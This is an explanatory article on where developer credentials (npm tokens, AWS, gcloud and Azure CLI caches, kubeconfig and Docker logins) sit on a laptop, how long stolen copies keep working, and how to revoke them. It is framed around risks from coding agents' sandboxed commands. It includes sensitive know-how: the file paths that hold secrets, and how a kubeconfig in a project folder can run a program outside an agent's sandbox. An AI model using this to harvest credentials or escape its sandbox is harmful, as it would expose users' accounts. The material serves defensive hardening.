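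GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) set November 19 as the date for revoking classic tokens, but the company revoked them on December 9. Since then, `npm login` has issued a session token that expires after two hours, and npm still requires the second factor to publish during the session. GitHub announced these changes in *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) and also made 2FA the default for new packages, while existing packages kept their settings.

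Automated systems cannot tap a security key, so GitHub let users create granular npm tokens that bypass 2FA. Somebody who stole one could use it to create more tokens or add a maintainer to a package, and so keep access after the original token expired. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced on July 31 that these tokens could no longer do either. They are also due to lose the ability to publish directly around January 2027. After that, they will be able to read private packages and queue new versions for a maintainer to approve with 2FA. npm calls this staged publishing and has offered it as an option since May 2026.

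The value of an `_authToken` line for npm's public registry therefore varies a great deal in December 2026:

| Token in the line | How long it works | Can its holder publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | No longer works | No |
| Session, from `npm login` | Two hours | Only with the second factor |
| Granular, read-only | Until the date its creator chose | No, but it can read private packages |
| Granular, with write access | 90 days at most | Usually only with the second factor |
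| Granular, with write access and 2FA bypass | 90 days at most | Yes, directly, until about January 2027 |

The new limits are a big improvement for developers who log in by hand, because a thief who copies the file overnight will most likely get an expired token. The 2FA-bypass token is the greater risk. It belongs on a build server, but anyone who has tested an automated release from a laptop may well have left one there.

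npm's rules also do not cover every token that people keep in `.npmrc`. Companies run private registries with lifetimes of their own, and GitHub's separate package registry takes a classic GitHub token in the same kind of line. GitHub said explicitly that the npm changes left its personal access tokens alone.

### Trusted publishing

A stolen token is less useful if it expires soon. Trusted publishing removes the need to store a token. It works with a build service such as GitHub Actions, which tests and packages code on its own servers when developers push a change or mark a release.

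The maintainer tells the registry which repository and which workflow (the file that lists the build steps) may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a short-lived signed statement identifying the repository and workflow. The statement follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another. The workflow sends the statement to the registry, which checks the signature, compares the details with what the maintainer registered, and returns an upload token. On PyPI the token works for 15 minutes. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* notes that it covers every project that has registered the same workflow, so one run can publish several packages. Nobody has to copy a secret into the build service, and no token remains on a developer's disk.

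PyPI (2023) introduced the method in April 2023, at first only for GitHub Actions. Rust's crates.io and npm both added it in July 2025, according to a GitHub timeline quoted in Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks*.

Trusted publishing accounted for about 10% of the files uploaded to PyPI in February 2024 and over 25% by October 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025). Nearly three quarters of uploads still relied on some kind of stored token. The figures don't separate tokens on laptops from the many on build servers that have not switched.

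### Who still needs a token on a laptop

Anyone who uploads to PyPI by hand still needs an API token, because a laptop has no build service to confirm who is uploading. npm users who publish by hand are better off because their sessions expire after two hours.

Developers who never publish anything still have to log in to install private packages. The *npm cheat sheet* from ApostropheCMS, which publishes packages and installs private ones, told users to expect to run `npm login` every two hours and mentioned a workaround for those who only need read access. A read-only token can't be used to harm other people's machines, but it does expose the company's private code.

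Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted publishing configuration per package, so a project with separate workflows for test versions and final releases could register only one of them. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that some maintainers kept a long-lived token for the rest. npm has since removed the limit, but those maintainers still have to revoke the old tokens.

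Even a developer with no publishing token may have a GitHub token on disk that amounts to one. Under trusted publishing, whoever controls the repository can publish the package. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* advises maintainers to treat a trusted publisher as if it were an API token, and points out that anyone who can commit freely to the repository can, by default, also change the publishing workflow. If Maya's `date-tidy` is published from GitHub this way, the token in her `~/.git-credentials` or `hosts.yml` is enough to push a malicious change and start a release. A classic token needs the extra `workflow` scope to alter a workflow file, but only `repo` to change the code that the workflow builds and packages.

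PyPI recommends running the publishing step in a protected environment that waits for a reviewer's approval. The reviewer should be somebody other than Maya, because GitHub also accepts these approvals through its API. If she can approve her own releases, the stolen token may be able to approve them too.

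## Cloud command-line tools: AWS, gcloud and Azure

Companies rent servers, databases and storage from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and developers manage them with the providers' command-line tools, `aws`, `gcloud` and `az`. Someone with Maya's cloud login can reach the systems that run her company's code and the customer data they hold. If she has broad permissions, a single command can copy a database or start a hundred servers at her employer's expense. The same login often gives access to the company's server clusters too.

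All three tools save logins on disk, since a program that quits after each command cannot keep a token in memory, as *How Azure CLI Manages Your Access Tokens* (2019) explains. Each tool uses its own directory:

| Tool | Linux and macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| `aws` | `~/.aws` | `%USERPROFILE%\.aws` |
| `gcloud` | `~/.config/gcloud` | `%APPDATA%\gcloud` |
| `az` | `~/.azure` | `%USERPROFILE%\.azure` |

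A command in a write-restricting sandbox can still read everything in these directories. Some files hold keys that work for years, and others hold tokens that expire within an hour.

### AWS access keys

An AWS account can have many IAM users, which are separate identities with their own permissions (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management). Each IAM user can have up to two access keys, and a key has two parts, an ID and a secret. Maya creates a key on the AWS website, runs `aws configure` and pastes in both parts. The tool writes them to `~/.aws/credentials`:

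```
[default]
aws_access_key_id = AKIAINVENTEDMAYA0001
aws_secret_access_key = invented/plum+harbor/not+a+real+secret42
```

The ID works like a user name. The secret signs requests, and the file stores it in plaintext. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* warns that anyone who gets hold of a key might have "permanent access to your account", because these keys have no expiry date. AWS starts the IDs of permanent keys with `AKIA` and those of temporary ones with `ASIA`, which helps anyone who finds a key in a log judge how serious the leak is.

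The heading in brackets names a profile. A developer who works for two clients may have a profile for each, plus one for a personal account, all in the same file. The tool uses `default` unless the command names another profile, but a program that reads the file gets all of them.

Permanent keys also turn up outside `~/.aws/credentials`. The file `~/.aws/config` is meant for harmless settings such as the preferred region, but the AWS command-line tool also reads keys stored there. AWS shows a key's secret only once, when the user creates the key, and offers it as a CSV download. A developer who loaded that file with `aws configure import` probably still has a second copy in the downloads folder, which a rule blocking reads of `~/.aws` doesn't cover.

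An access key grants the same permissions as its IAM user. Administrators can limit a user to reading one storage bucket, but small teams often attach the ready-made policy `AdministratorAccess` and leave it there. A key for the root user, the identity that comes with the account, is more dangerous because nobody can narrow its permissions and its holder can close the account. AWS tells customers not to create root keys.

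### Temporary AWS credentials

Temporary credentials have a third part, a session token:

```
[shop-dev]
aws_access_key_id = ASIAINVENTEDMAYA0002
aws_secret_access_key = invented/another+not+a+real+secret+77
aws_session_token = invented-session-token-9d41c0
```

AWS rejects requests signed with this key unless they include the session token, and after the expiry time it rejects them even with the token. The credentials can reach the laptop in several ways, each of which leaves different data on the disk.

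The simplest option is to exchange a permanent key for a temporary one. A developer whose company requires a second factor can run `aws configure mfa-login`, type in a one-time code and get temporary credentials in a new profile. For an IAM user, these credentials last 12 hours by default and can last up to 36. The permanent key stays in the same file, but a thief who has only that key can do little if the company's policies require the second factor for everything important.

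Another way is to assume a role, a set of permissions that a user takes on for a limited time. In `~/.aws/config`, Maya can define a profile that names a role and the profile whose key may assume it:

```
[profile shop-deploy]
role_arn = arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/deploy
source_profile = default
```

When Maya runs a command with `shop-deploy`, the tool uses her default key to request credentials for the role and saves them in `~/.aws/cli/cache`. They last an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the role's settings allow it, and the tool requests new ones when they expire. Roles help prevent accidents because Maya does not have deployment rights while doing other work. They protect much less against theft when the source profile holds a permanent key, because anyone who copies the whole directory can also request role credentials.

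### AWS single sign-on

Larger companies usually avoid giving employees permanent keys by using IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service. Maya runs `aws sso login` and approves the login in her browser, without using the `credentials` file. Her `config` file lists the account numbers and role names, which are not secret, but the AWS tool stores an access token and a refresh token in a plaintext file under `~/.aws/sso/cache`.

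When Maya then runs a command, the tool exchanges the access token for temporary credentials for one role in one account and saves them in `~/.aws/cli/cache`. The access token lasts an hour, but the tool can renew it while Maya's session is open. The company sets the session length. AWS's *User interactive sessions* gives a default of eight hours and a range of 15 minutes to 90 days, so a stolen token cache can remain usable for up to eight hours by default, or up to 90 days at the maximum setting.

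The role credentials in `cli/cache` give access to one account, but the token in `sso/cache` can get credentials for every account and role that the company has assigned to Maya. Many developers use one session for both a development profile and a production profile, as in an example in the AWS manual. If Maya tells a coding agent to use the development profile, the agent's commands can still read the token that can get production credentials.

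Running `aws sso logout` deletes the cached credentials on the laptop and ends the session, so the refresh token stops working. But role credentials that AWS has already issued keep working until they expire, so that long-running jobs don't fail halfway. They last an hour by default and up to 12 hours, according to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*. The same delay applies when an administrator disables or deletes the user, so an administrator who suspects a theft also has to revoke the role sessions.

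### The `aws login` command

Many people who use AWS on their own or in a small company have no single sign-on. They sign in to the website with a password, and until recently they had to create a permanent key to use the command line. In November 2025, AWS introduced `aws login` for them (AWS, 2025). The command opens the browser, the user signs in as usual, and the tool receives credentials that expire after 15 minutes. The tool renews them automatically for up to 12 hours, after which the user must sign in again.

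Signing in with `aws login` removes the need to keep long-term credentials on the machine, which is an improvement. However, according to AWS's *Login credentials provider*, the tool saves the refresh token in the same JSON file as the credentials, in `~/.aws/login/cache`, so a copy of that file is useful until the session expires.

The root user can also run `aws login`, with no extra permission. If someone signs in to the AWS website as root and then runs the command, the most powerful login in the account stays on disk for the rest of the session. AWS recommends that companies with many accounts delete the root logins of all but the central account. It also records each `aws login` in CloudTrail, its activity log, with the network address the request came from, so an administrator can look for logins from unexpected places.

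`aws logout` deletes the cached files. AWS describes no further effect, so a copy on another machine may keep working until the session ends. The command also doesn't remove the permanent key Maya created with the old method in 2022, which works until she deletes it.

### gcloud and its two logins

Google's tool can leave two separate logins on the same laptop. The first comes from `gcloud auth login`, which lets a developer run `gcloud` commands. The tool saves the refresh token in a database file, `credentials.db`, and recent access tokens in another, `access_tokens.db`. Google considers the format private to `gcloud`, but that does not stop other programs from reading the files. The tokens in them are not encrypted, according to Google Cloud's manual for IAP Desktop, another of its tools, which does encrypt the tokens it stores.

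`credentials.db` may not be the only copy. *Google Cloud Application default credentials vs your personal gcloud credentials* (2020) describes a `legacy_credentials` folder where `gcloud` kept the same refresh token in a plaintext file for older programs. Anyone who wants to keep an agent out should block the whole `~/.config/gcloud` directory, since blocking one file leaves the others readable.

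The second login is for programs that Maya writes. She runs `gcloud auth application-default login`, approves it in the browser, and the tool creates `application_default_credentials.json` in the same directory:

```
{
  "client_id": "invented-764.apps.example.com",
  "client_secret": "invented-5521",
  "refresh_token": "invented-1-03ab77",
  "type": "authorized_user"
}
```

The client ID and client secret normally identify the `gcloud` program and are the same for all its users, so the refresh token is the sensitive part.

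Google's programming libraries automatically check the environment variable `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS`, then this file, and finally, on a Google server, the identity attached to that server. This lets the same code run unchanged on a laptop and in production. It also lets a test script run by an agent act on Google Cloud as Maya, even though the script mentions no login, much as a Python script can pick up a password from `.netrc`.

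According to Google, access tokens made from this file cover all of Google Cloud by default, so only Maya's own permissions limit what they can do. She can request narrower tokens with the `--scopes` option. The two logins are independent, so `gcloud auth revoke` cancels only the first, and the second stays in force if she forgets to run `gcloud auth application-default revoke`.

### Service account keys

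A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person. A developer can create a key for one with a `gcloud` command, which saves it as a JSON file, often called `key.json`, in whatever folder the developer names. The file contains a private key that a program uses to sign a request for an access token. Unless the organization has set a limit, the key works until someone deletes it.

Google discourages service account key files more strongly than any other kind, and warns in its manual that a thief can use a key without any additional information. There is no password to reset and no second factor, and a service account's permissions are often broad because they have to cover everything an application does.

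A Google Cloud service account key, often saved as `key.json`, tends to end up in the downloads folder or in the project where the coding agent works. A rule that blocks `~/.config/gcloud` covers neither place. Developers usually point programs to the file by setting `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS` in a shell startup file, so an agent that reads the startup file can find the key. Organizations can forbid the creation of new keys, but this doesn't affect existing ones.

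### When a session limit stops a refresh token

A Google access token lasts an hour. `gcloud` then renews it with the refresh token, and Google does not ask for Maya's password or second factor again. Google Cloud warns that a thief with the refresh token can also keep renewing access "indefinitely", and that the activity log shows the thief's requests as Maya's.

For that reason Google classes both of Maya's logins as long-lived credentials, although the access tokens they produce are short-lived. A refresh token stops working when the user or an administrator revokes it. It also expires after six months without use, but a thief can prevent that by using it.

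An organization can make sessions end much sooner. In March 2023, Google (2023) announced that companies whose Google Cloud sessions never expired would move to a 16-hour limit. Administrators can choose any limit from one to 24 hours. The limit runs from the time of sign-in, even if the session is in constant use. If Maya signs in at 9 a.m., Google stops accepting her refresh token by itself at 1 a.m. the next day and asks her to sign in again with her password or a security key. A thief who has only the file cannot do that.

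This limit is probably the most effective protection described here for a token on a laptop, since it works even if nobody notices the theft. But administrators can turn it off, and they can exempt chosen applications, which Google suggests for programs that run on a server with a person's login. A personal Google account has no administrator to set the limit. The limit also doesn't apply to service account keys, because no person signs in.

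### Azure's token cache

Until late 2021, the Azure tool (`az`) stored its tokens in plaintext in `~/.azure/accessTokens.json` on every system. Version 2.30.0 switched to the Microsoft Authentication Library (MSAL) and stopped writing that file. The tool now uses a file named `msal_token_cache`, which it encrypts on Windows but leaves in plaintext on Linux and macOS, where the exposure is much the same as before. On macOS, the GitHub tool stores its tokens in the keychain, but `az` does not by default.

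On Windows, the encryption key belongs to the user's Windows account, so a copy of the file taken to another computer or found in a backup is useless. The encryption is weaker against a command that an agent starts on the same machine, because any program running as Maya can have Windows decrypt her data. An even easier route is to run `az account get-access-token`, which prints a working token for scripts that need one. Running the agent's commands under a separate Windows account, as the stronger of Codex's two Windows modes can do, should block both routes.

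The Azure CLI's token cache holds an access token, which usually lasts a little over an hour, and a refresh token. Microsoft's *Authenticate to Azure using Azure CLI* explains how the refresh token is used to renew the access token but doesn't give a lifetime for either. A refresh token of this type lasts 90 days by default, and each renewal issues a new one that lasts another 90 days, so an account in regular use can stay logged in for years. An administrator can end the login sooner by revoking the user's sessions or requiring users to sign in again at set intervals.

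The login covers every subscription Maya can access (a subscription is Azure's unit for billing and permissions). `azureProfile.json`, stored next to the token cache, lists them by name. It contains no secrets, but it would save a thief some searching.

Azure's equivalent of a service account is the service principal, which can log in with a secret, in effect a password for a program. If Maya uses one on her laptop, `az` saves the secret in `~/.azure` for later logins. This file, too, is encrypted on Windows but not on Linux or macOS. Whoever creates the secret chooses when it expires, and the `az` command for creating service principals defaults to one year. People usually pass the secret to `az login` as an argument, which also saves it in the shell history.

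The old `accessTokens.json` also contained these secrets. The tokens in a backup from 2021 have certainly expired, but a secret with a distant end date might still work. Newer versions of `az` can log in as a service principal with a signed statement from another service, the method trusted publishing uses, so there is no secret to save. Similarly, the AWS and Google tools can get credentials on demand from a helper program.

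### The same file, copied at noon on Monday

Suppose a malicious script copies a credential file from Maya's laptop at noon on Monday, and she finds out at ten o'clock on Wednesday. The file's contents determine what the thief can do in the meantime.

If the file held a permanent AWS key, the thief has had access for 46 hours and could keep it for years unless Maya deletes the key at AWS. Deleting the file from the laptop doesn't disable the key, and neither does changing the password of the laptop or the AWS website. Even deleting the key may not be enough, because the thief could have used it at 9:59 on Wednesday to get temporary credentials, which can last 36 hours and would then work until 21:59 on Thursday. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* therefore advises changing the user's permissions too. AWS checks permissions at every request, so this stops the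 temporary credentials from being usable within minutes.

If the file held a one-hour token that the tool had fetched at 11:40, the copy stopped working at 12:40, so by Wednesday there is nothing left to cancel. A program that used the token as soon as it arrived would have had forty minutes of access, though a person who looks through stolen files in the evening would have been too late. Maya still has to find the script, because it could copy a fresh token every time the agent runs the tests.

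A refresh token falls between these two, and the range is wide. The table assumes that Maya signed in at 9:00 on Monday.

| Secret in the file | If nobody acts, the copy works until | What ends it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent AWS key | No end | Deleting the key, and removing the user's permissions in case of temporary credentials |
| One-hour AWS role credentials, fetched at 11:40 | 12:40 on Monday | Revoking the role's sessions |
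| Refresh token from `aws login` | 21:00 on Monday at the latest | Removing the user's permissions |
| Refresh token from AWS single sign-on, default session | 17:00 on Monday | Ending the session |
| The same, with the longest session | About three months | Ending the session |
| `gcloud` refresh token with a 16-hour limit | 1:00 on Tuesday | Revoking the token |
| `gcloud` refresh token with no limit | No end while the thief keeps using it | Revoking the token |
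| `az` refresh token | 90 days, or longer if the thief keeps renewing it | Revoking the user's sessions |

Credentials that a thief obtains just before the refresh token expires can keep working afterward. With AWS single sign-on, role credentials issued at 16:59 work until 17:59 by default, or until 4:59 the next morning if the company allows the 12-hour maximum.

The AWS button that revokes a role's sessions adds a rule that rejects temporary credentials issued before the button was clicked. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* notes that this rule does not affect permanent keys. If an administrator responds to a stolen laptop only by revoking sessions, any permanent keys on it, which are the most dangerous secrets, will still work.

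Companies can also make stolen credentials less useful from the start by setting up a data perimeter, which accepts requests only from their own networks or accounts. *State of Cloud Security* (2026), by the cloud monitoring vendor Datadog, reports that 55% of organizations on AWS had some form of data perimeter, up from 40% a year earlier. Most of them protect individual storage buckets, and very few apply a rule to the whole organization. A key stolen from an average developer therefore still works from almost anywhere for most purposes.

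### How many old keys are still in use

The same survey has the latest figures on old keys. Datadog analyzed a sample of thousands of organizations, all of them its customers, with data from September 2026, and published the results in November. It looked at identities with at least one active key and worked out how many had one more than three years old:

| Identity | Share with a key over three years old, 2023 | Same, 2026 |
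|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM users | 20% | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | About 17% | 29% |
| Applications in Microsoft Entra ID, which manages Azure logins | Below the 2024 peak of about 17% | About 13% |

Azure's better result may owe something to its secrets having an end date.

These shares are percentages of users and service accounts. Datadog did not publish the share of organizations with at least one old key, which is probably much higher, since a single forgotten key is enough to count an organization. Its closest figures cover automated builds on GitHub Actions. Among organizations that use GitHub Actions with AWS, 46% still relied on long-lived keys for at least some builds, compared with 78% for Google Cloud and 95% for Azure. Those keys are meant for build servers, but somebody had to create each one, often on a laptop.

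Datadog also reported that 37% of organizations had people signing in to the AWS website as IAM users, down from 41% in 2025 and 45% in 2024. These percentages cover password sign-ins, not access keys.

Companies are moving their employees to single sign-on, but this does not delete the keys people created earlier, so the remaining keys grow older. The share of AWS users with a key more than one year old has hardly changed. It was 60% in 2024 and 59% in 2025 (Datadog, 2025), and the latest data imply about 57%.

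New long-lived keys also continue to appear. Nearly half of organizations that use Gemini models through Google Cloud had long-lived Gemini API keys. On Azure, 97% of organizations using the equivalent service had left its automatically created keys enabled. These keys are worth stealing because criminals can resell the access.

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (August 2026) examines whether leaked keys are disabled or replaced. The company, which makes the TruffleHog scanner, had collected AWS keys from public places such as code repositories and datasets since August 2022. On August 10, 2026 it retested 10,616 of them, and 88% still worked. Of the 2,903 working keys whose creation date it could read, half were more than five years old. Only 13.7% had a newer key beside them, which would suggest that the owner had at least begun to replace the old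 one.

Truffle Security counted 768 working keys that gave full control of a company's AWS account, 526 of them root keys. Most of the other keys were far less alarming. The median account had spent three cents in July, which suggests an abandoned experiment, though nine accounts had spent more than $10,000. The sample also overrepresents neglected keys, because it includes only published keys that worked when the scanner first found them, and careful owners cancel a leaked key within the hour. It is therefore weak evidence of how many keys on ordinary laptops are this old.

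Some owners are slow to act on a warning that their key is public. When AWS finds a public key, it can attach a policy to the user that restricts what the key can do, and it notifies the owner. Of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to IAM users, 929 had this policy. For 112 of them, the policy was a version that AWS stopped using in 2023, so the owners had left those keys active for about three years after being notified.

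## kubeconfig and Docker's config.json

Companies usually run their programs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and starts from a read-only template called an image. Docker builds images and runs containers on one machine, while Kubernetes runs containers across a group of servers called a cluster. Both tools keep logins in the home directory. Someone with a developer's Kubernetes login can control running programs, and the developer's Docker login can let them change the images those programs start from.

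### Clusters, users and contexts

Developers control Kubernetes with kubectl, which reads `~/.kube/config` by default. The general name for a file in this format is kubeconfig. Here is an invented one:

```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Config
clusters:
- name: shop-test
  cluster:
    server: https://test.example.com:6443
    certificate-authority-data: aW52ZW50ZWQtY2E=
- name: shop-live
  cluster:
    server: https://live.example.com:6443
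    certificate-authority-data: aW52ZW50ZWQtY2E=
users:
- name: maya-test
  user:
    client-certificate-data: aW52ZW50ZWQtY2VydA==
    client-key-data: aW52ZW50ZWQta2V5
- name: maya-live
  user:
    token: inv-live-60b2e9
contexts:
- name: test
  context:
    cluster: shop-test
    user: maya-test
- name: live
  context:
    cluster: shop-live
    user: maya-live
current-context: test
```

The `clusters` part lists server addresses. The `certificate-authority-data` line holds a public certificate that kubectl uses to check that it has reached the right server, so it is not secret. The `users` part holds the logins. A context combines a cluster with a user and, optionally, a namespace, which is a named section of a cluster. kubectl uses the context set in `current-context` unless it is given another.

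Maya is working in `test`, but a program that reads the file also gets the token for the live cluster, just as a program that reads `~/.aws/credentials` gets every profile. A program can also reach the live cluster without reading the file itself, by adding `--context live` to a kubectl command. An agent that only needs to know which clusters exist can run `kubectl config view`, which hides keys and tokens unless `--raw` is added, while `cat` shows them.

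The logins may also be spread over several files. Kubernetes' *Configure Access to Multiple Clusters* explains that the `KUBECONFIG` environment variable can list multiple kubeconfig files, which kubectl merges. If a developer downloads a kubeconfig, keeps it outside `~/.kube` and adds it to that list, blocking `~/.kube` doesn't protect the login in it.

### What a user entry can hold

`maya-test` has a client certificate and a private key. The certificate is a signed statement of who Maya is, and kubectl uses the key to prove that it may use the certificate, without sending the key itself. Some kubeconfig files give the paths of separate certificate and key files. Fields ending in `-data` embed the contents in base64 instead, so the key above decodes to `invented-key`. Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide* notes that these keys cannot be protected with a password, so anyone who can read the file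 can use the key.

`maya-live` has a bearer token. On many clusters, such a token belongs to a service account, the Kubernetes counterpart of a Google service account. Older versions of Kubernetes stored service account tokens inside the cluster with no expiry date, and these work until an administrator deletes the account. The newer command `kubectl create token` issues tokens that expire after an hour by default. A developer who wanted kubectl to keep working may well have chosen the older kind.

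A user entry can name a command that fetches a secret, rather than storing the secret itself. kubectl runs the command, reads a token or certificate from its output, and sends that to the cluster. The large cloud providers use this method.

The format also has fields for a user name and password. Kubernetes calls storing passwords there risky and recommends a command instead.

### Why a leaked client certificate is hard to revoke

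AWS can cancel an access key because it looks up the key when a request arrives. Kubernetes keeps no list of client certificates or human users to check. Each cluster has a certificate authority, a key that signs certificates for its users and servers. When someone connects with a client certificate, the cluster checks that this authority signed it and that it has not expired, then reads the person's user name and groups from it. Kubernetes' *Authenticating*, in the edition for version 1.36 (2026), states that Kubernetes does not support revocation and that every certificate "remains valid until it expires".

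An administrator who learns that somebody has copied Maya's certificate can still remove the user `maya`'s permissions, because Kubernetes checks permissions separately from identity. Most clusters do this with role-based access control (RBAC), a set of rules that give roles to users and groups. If a rule gives the role to `maya` by name, deleting that rule immediately makes the stolen certificate almost useless. Maya then needs a certificate under a different name, because restoring `maya`'s permissions would also restore the thief's access.

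Revoking access is harder if Maya's rights come from a group such as `developers`, because the group's name is in the certificate and nobody can remove it from a stolen copy. The administrator has to take the rights away from the whole group and issue new certificates to everyone else in it.

The other option is to replace the certificate authority. That shuts out the thief, but it invalidates every other certificate the authority signed, including ones the cluster's own servers may rely on, so a mistake can take the cluster down. Kubernetes also keeps no permanent record of the certificates it has issued, so an administrator who hasn't kept her own list cannot be sure which ones are still in use.

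For these reasons, the *Hardening Guide* recommends an external login service for production clusters with several users, and short lifetimes for any client certificates in use. Datadog Security Labs' *kubernetes security fundamentals part 3* also advises against giving users client certificates. These certificates remain common because they need no extra service and the standard setup tool automatically creates one for the administrator.

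### The administrator's file from kubeadm

That tool is kubeadm, which the Kubernetes project provides for people who build clusters on their own servers. It writes a kubeconfig named `admin.conf` on the first server, and the setup instructions tell the user to copy it to `~/.kube/config`. If Maya follows them for a cluster she administers from her laptop, her agent's commands can read a file that gives full control of that cluster. That includes running any container and reading the cluster's Secrets, where Kubernetes keeps passwords and tokens for the programs it runs.

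According to Kubernetes' *Certificate Management with kubeadm*, the certificate in `admin.conf` lasts a year by default, and kubeadm renews it whenever the administrator upgrades the cluster. Renewal creates a new certificate but leaves the old one valid, so a stolen copy works until it expires.

Until version 1.29, released in December 2023, a stolen `admin.conf` was even harder to deal with. Its certificate put the holder in a group called `system:masters`, which bypasses RBAC, so an administrator had no permissions to take away. Kubernetes' *KEP-4214* (2023), the proposal for changing this, explained that replacing the certificate authority was the only remedy. Since 1.29, kubeadm creates two files:

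| File | Group in the certificate | Does RBAC limit it? | How to stop a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `admin.conf`, before 1.29 | `system:masters` | No | Replace the certificate authority |
| `admin.conf`, since 1.29 | `kubeadm:cluster-admins` | Yes | Remove the role from the group |
| `super-admin.conf`, since 1.29 | `system:masters` | No | Replace the certificate authority |

`super-admin.conf` is for emergencies, such as a mistake in the access rules that locks out the ordinary administrators. Users are expected to move it somewhere safe, and a laptop's home directory is a poor choice.

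The change surprised some users. raesene's *when is admin not admin* (2024) describes a new cluster that refused a request made with `admin.conf`, which the old rules would have allowed. raesene, who writes about Kubernetes security, decoded the certificate, found the new group, and traced the change to a request he had filed in 2021.

A stolen copy of the new `admin.conf` still gives full control of the cluster, but an administrator who notices the theft can now revoke that access within minutes. This also locks out everyone else who copied the file, because they all share one user name and group. They also appear under the same name in the cluster's logs. Kubernetes therefore advises against sharing either file and recommends a separate kubeconfig for each person, with only the rights that person needs. The kubeadm manual has an example kubeconfig that is valid for 24 hours.

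Upgrading to 1.29 replaced `admin.conf` on the servers but not the copies in people's home directories. Those copies kept the old, unrestricted group until their certificates expired, up to a year later by default.

### Managed clusters, where the file may hold no secret

Many companies rent their clusters from a cloud provider. On Amazon's service, EKS, Maya runs `aws eks update-kubeconfig`, which adds an entry like this:

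```
users:
- name: maya-live
  user:
    exec:
      apiVersion: client.authentication.k8s.io/v1beta1
      command: aws
      args: [eks, get-token, --cluster-name, shop-live]
```

Maya's kubeconfig for EKS contains no key or token. When she runs a kubectl command, kubectl calls `aws eks get-token`, which returns a token that works for about 15 minutes. According to AWS's *Connect kubectl to an EKS cluster by creating a kubeconfig file*, the AWS tool uses the same login for this as for its other commands, unless the user names a role.

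Someone who copies only this kubeconfig learns the cluster's address and perhaps an account number, but with only `~/.aws` they can recreate the kubeconfig in one command if Maya's permissions allow her to look up the cluster. So on EKS, a rule that blocks reads of `~/.kube` but leaves `~/.aws` open protects very little. Blocking `~/.aws` protects the cluster too, although kubectl will then usually fail inside the sandbox.

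GKE, Google's Kubernetes service, needs a plugin named `gke-gcloud-auth-plugin`. According to Google Cloud, cluster access can use either of the two logins that `gcloud` saves, so Maya should revoke both after a theft.

*gke gcloud auth plugin and multiple accounts usage*, a developer's blog post on yfxie-com.pages.dev, shows that the plugin also caches an access token and its expiry time in `~/.kube/gke_gcloud_auth_plugin_cache`. One user complained on GitHub that the plugin kept returning the cached token after he had switched to another account. The `.kube` directory can therefore hold a working token even when the kubeconfig does not, though a copied token works for an hour at most.

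Azure's plugin, kubelogin, likewise has a token cache in `~/.kube/cache/kubelogin`, according to Microsoft's *kubelogin authentication*. Users can also set it to use the login of the `az` tool. The `--admin` option of `az aks get-credentials`, the command that creates the kubeconfig, matters more because it gives the user a client certificate with full control of the cluster. baeke.info's *A quick look at azure/kubelogin* (2021) reported that engineers often used this option to avoid the ordinary login, and advised against it. Someone who used it once may still have that certificate in the kubeconfig.

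Some providers include the secret in the kubeconfig. CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI work, embeds an access token in the kubeconfig files that users generate on its website. You can only tell what a particular kubeconfig gives access to by looking at its `users` entries.

### Commands in a kubeconfig

A kubeconfig can name any program for kubectl to run, and kubectl runs it with the user's full privileges and without telling the user (Kubernetes, 2026). The Kubernetes manual advises people to inspect an unfamiliar kubeconfig as carefully as a shell script.

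This weakens a coding agent's sandbox indirectly. A sandboxed command can't write to `~/.kube/config`, but it can create or change a kubeconfig in the project folder. The path to the command that kubeconfig specifies can be relative to the file, so the program can be in the same folder. If Maya later uses that kubeconfig in her own terminal, kubectl runs the program outside the sandbox, with access to her files and an open network.

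Version 1.35 added a setting that limits which programs kubectl may start. Maya can forbid all of them or allow a list, preferably by full path. By default, kubectl still allows everything, and it checks a listed program's name or location but not its contents. The setting is mainly useful to people who know which one or two login programs they need.

### The `auths` entry and base64

Docker's login file is shorter and easier to misread. A registry is a server that stores images, and Docker Hub is the largest public one. If a developer named Alice logs in to her company's registry with the password `s3cret`, Docker may write this to `~/.docker/config.json`:

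```
{
  "auths": {
    "registry.example.com": {
      "auth": "YWxpY2U6czNjcmV0"
    }
  }
}
```

The value looks like an encrypted password or a random token. In fact Docker has joined the user name and password with a colon, giving `alice:s3cret`, and converted the result to base64. Base64 takes three characters of ordinary text at a time and writes them as four characters from a fixed set of 64:

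| Text | `ali` | `ce:` | `s3c` | `ret` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | `YWxp` | `Y2U6` | `czNj` | `cmV0` |

The three letters of `ali` take eight bits each, or 24 in total. Base64 splits these into four groups of six bits, with values 24, 22, 49 and 41. These are the positions, counting from zero, of `Y`, `W`, `x` and `p` in the standard Base64 alphabet. Anyone can reverse the process with the same public alphabet and no key, and language models can often decode a short string without running code.

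Base64 exists to carry data through systems that might mishandle unusual characters. Web requests with a user name and password encode them the same way, which is probably why Docker's file does too. The encoding stops someone from reading the password over Alice's shoulder but offers little other protection.

Podman, an alternative to Docker, has a similar file called `auth.json`. CentOS's *containers-auth.json* describes credentials built the same way, from a user name, a colon and a password. Podman normally keeps the file outside `~/.docker`, so blocking access to Docker's directory doesn't protect it.

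### Where Docker saves a login

Docker warns users when it writes a login to `config.json`. In Co-op Cloud's *Docker CLI*, a copy of Docker's source code, the message begins "WARNING! Your credentials are stored unencrypted in", gives the path, and tells the user to configure a credential helper. The next line is "Login Succeeded", which is probably the line most people read. A comment in the code discusses asking for confirmation in future and the risk of breaking scripts that already log in this way.

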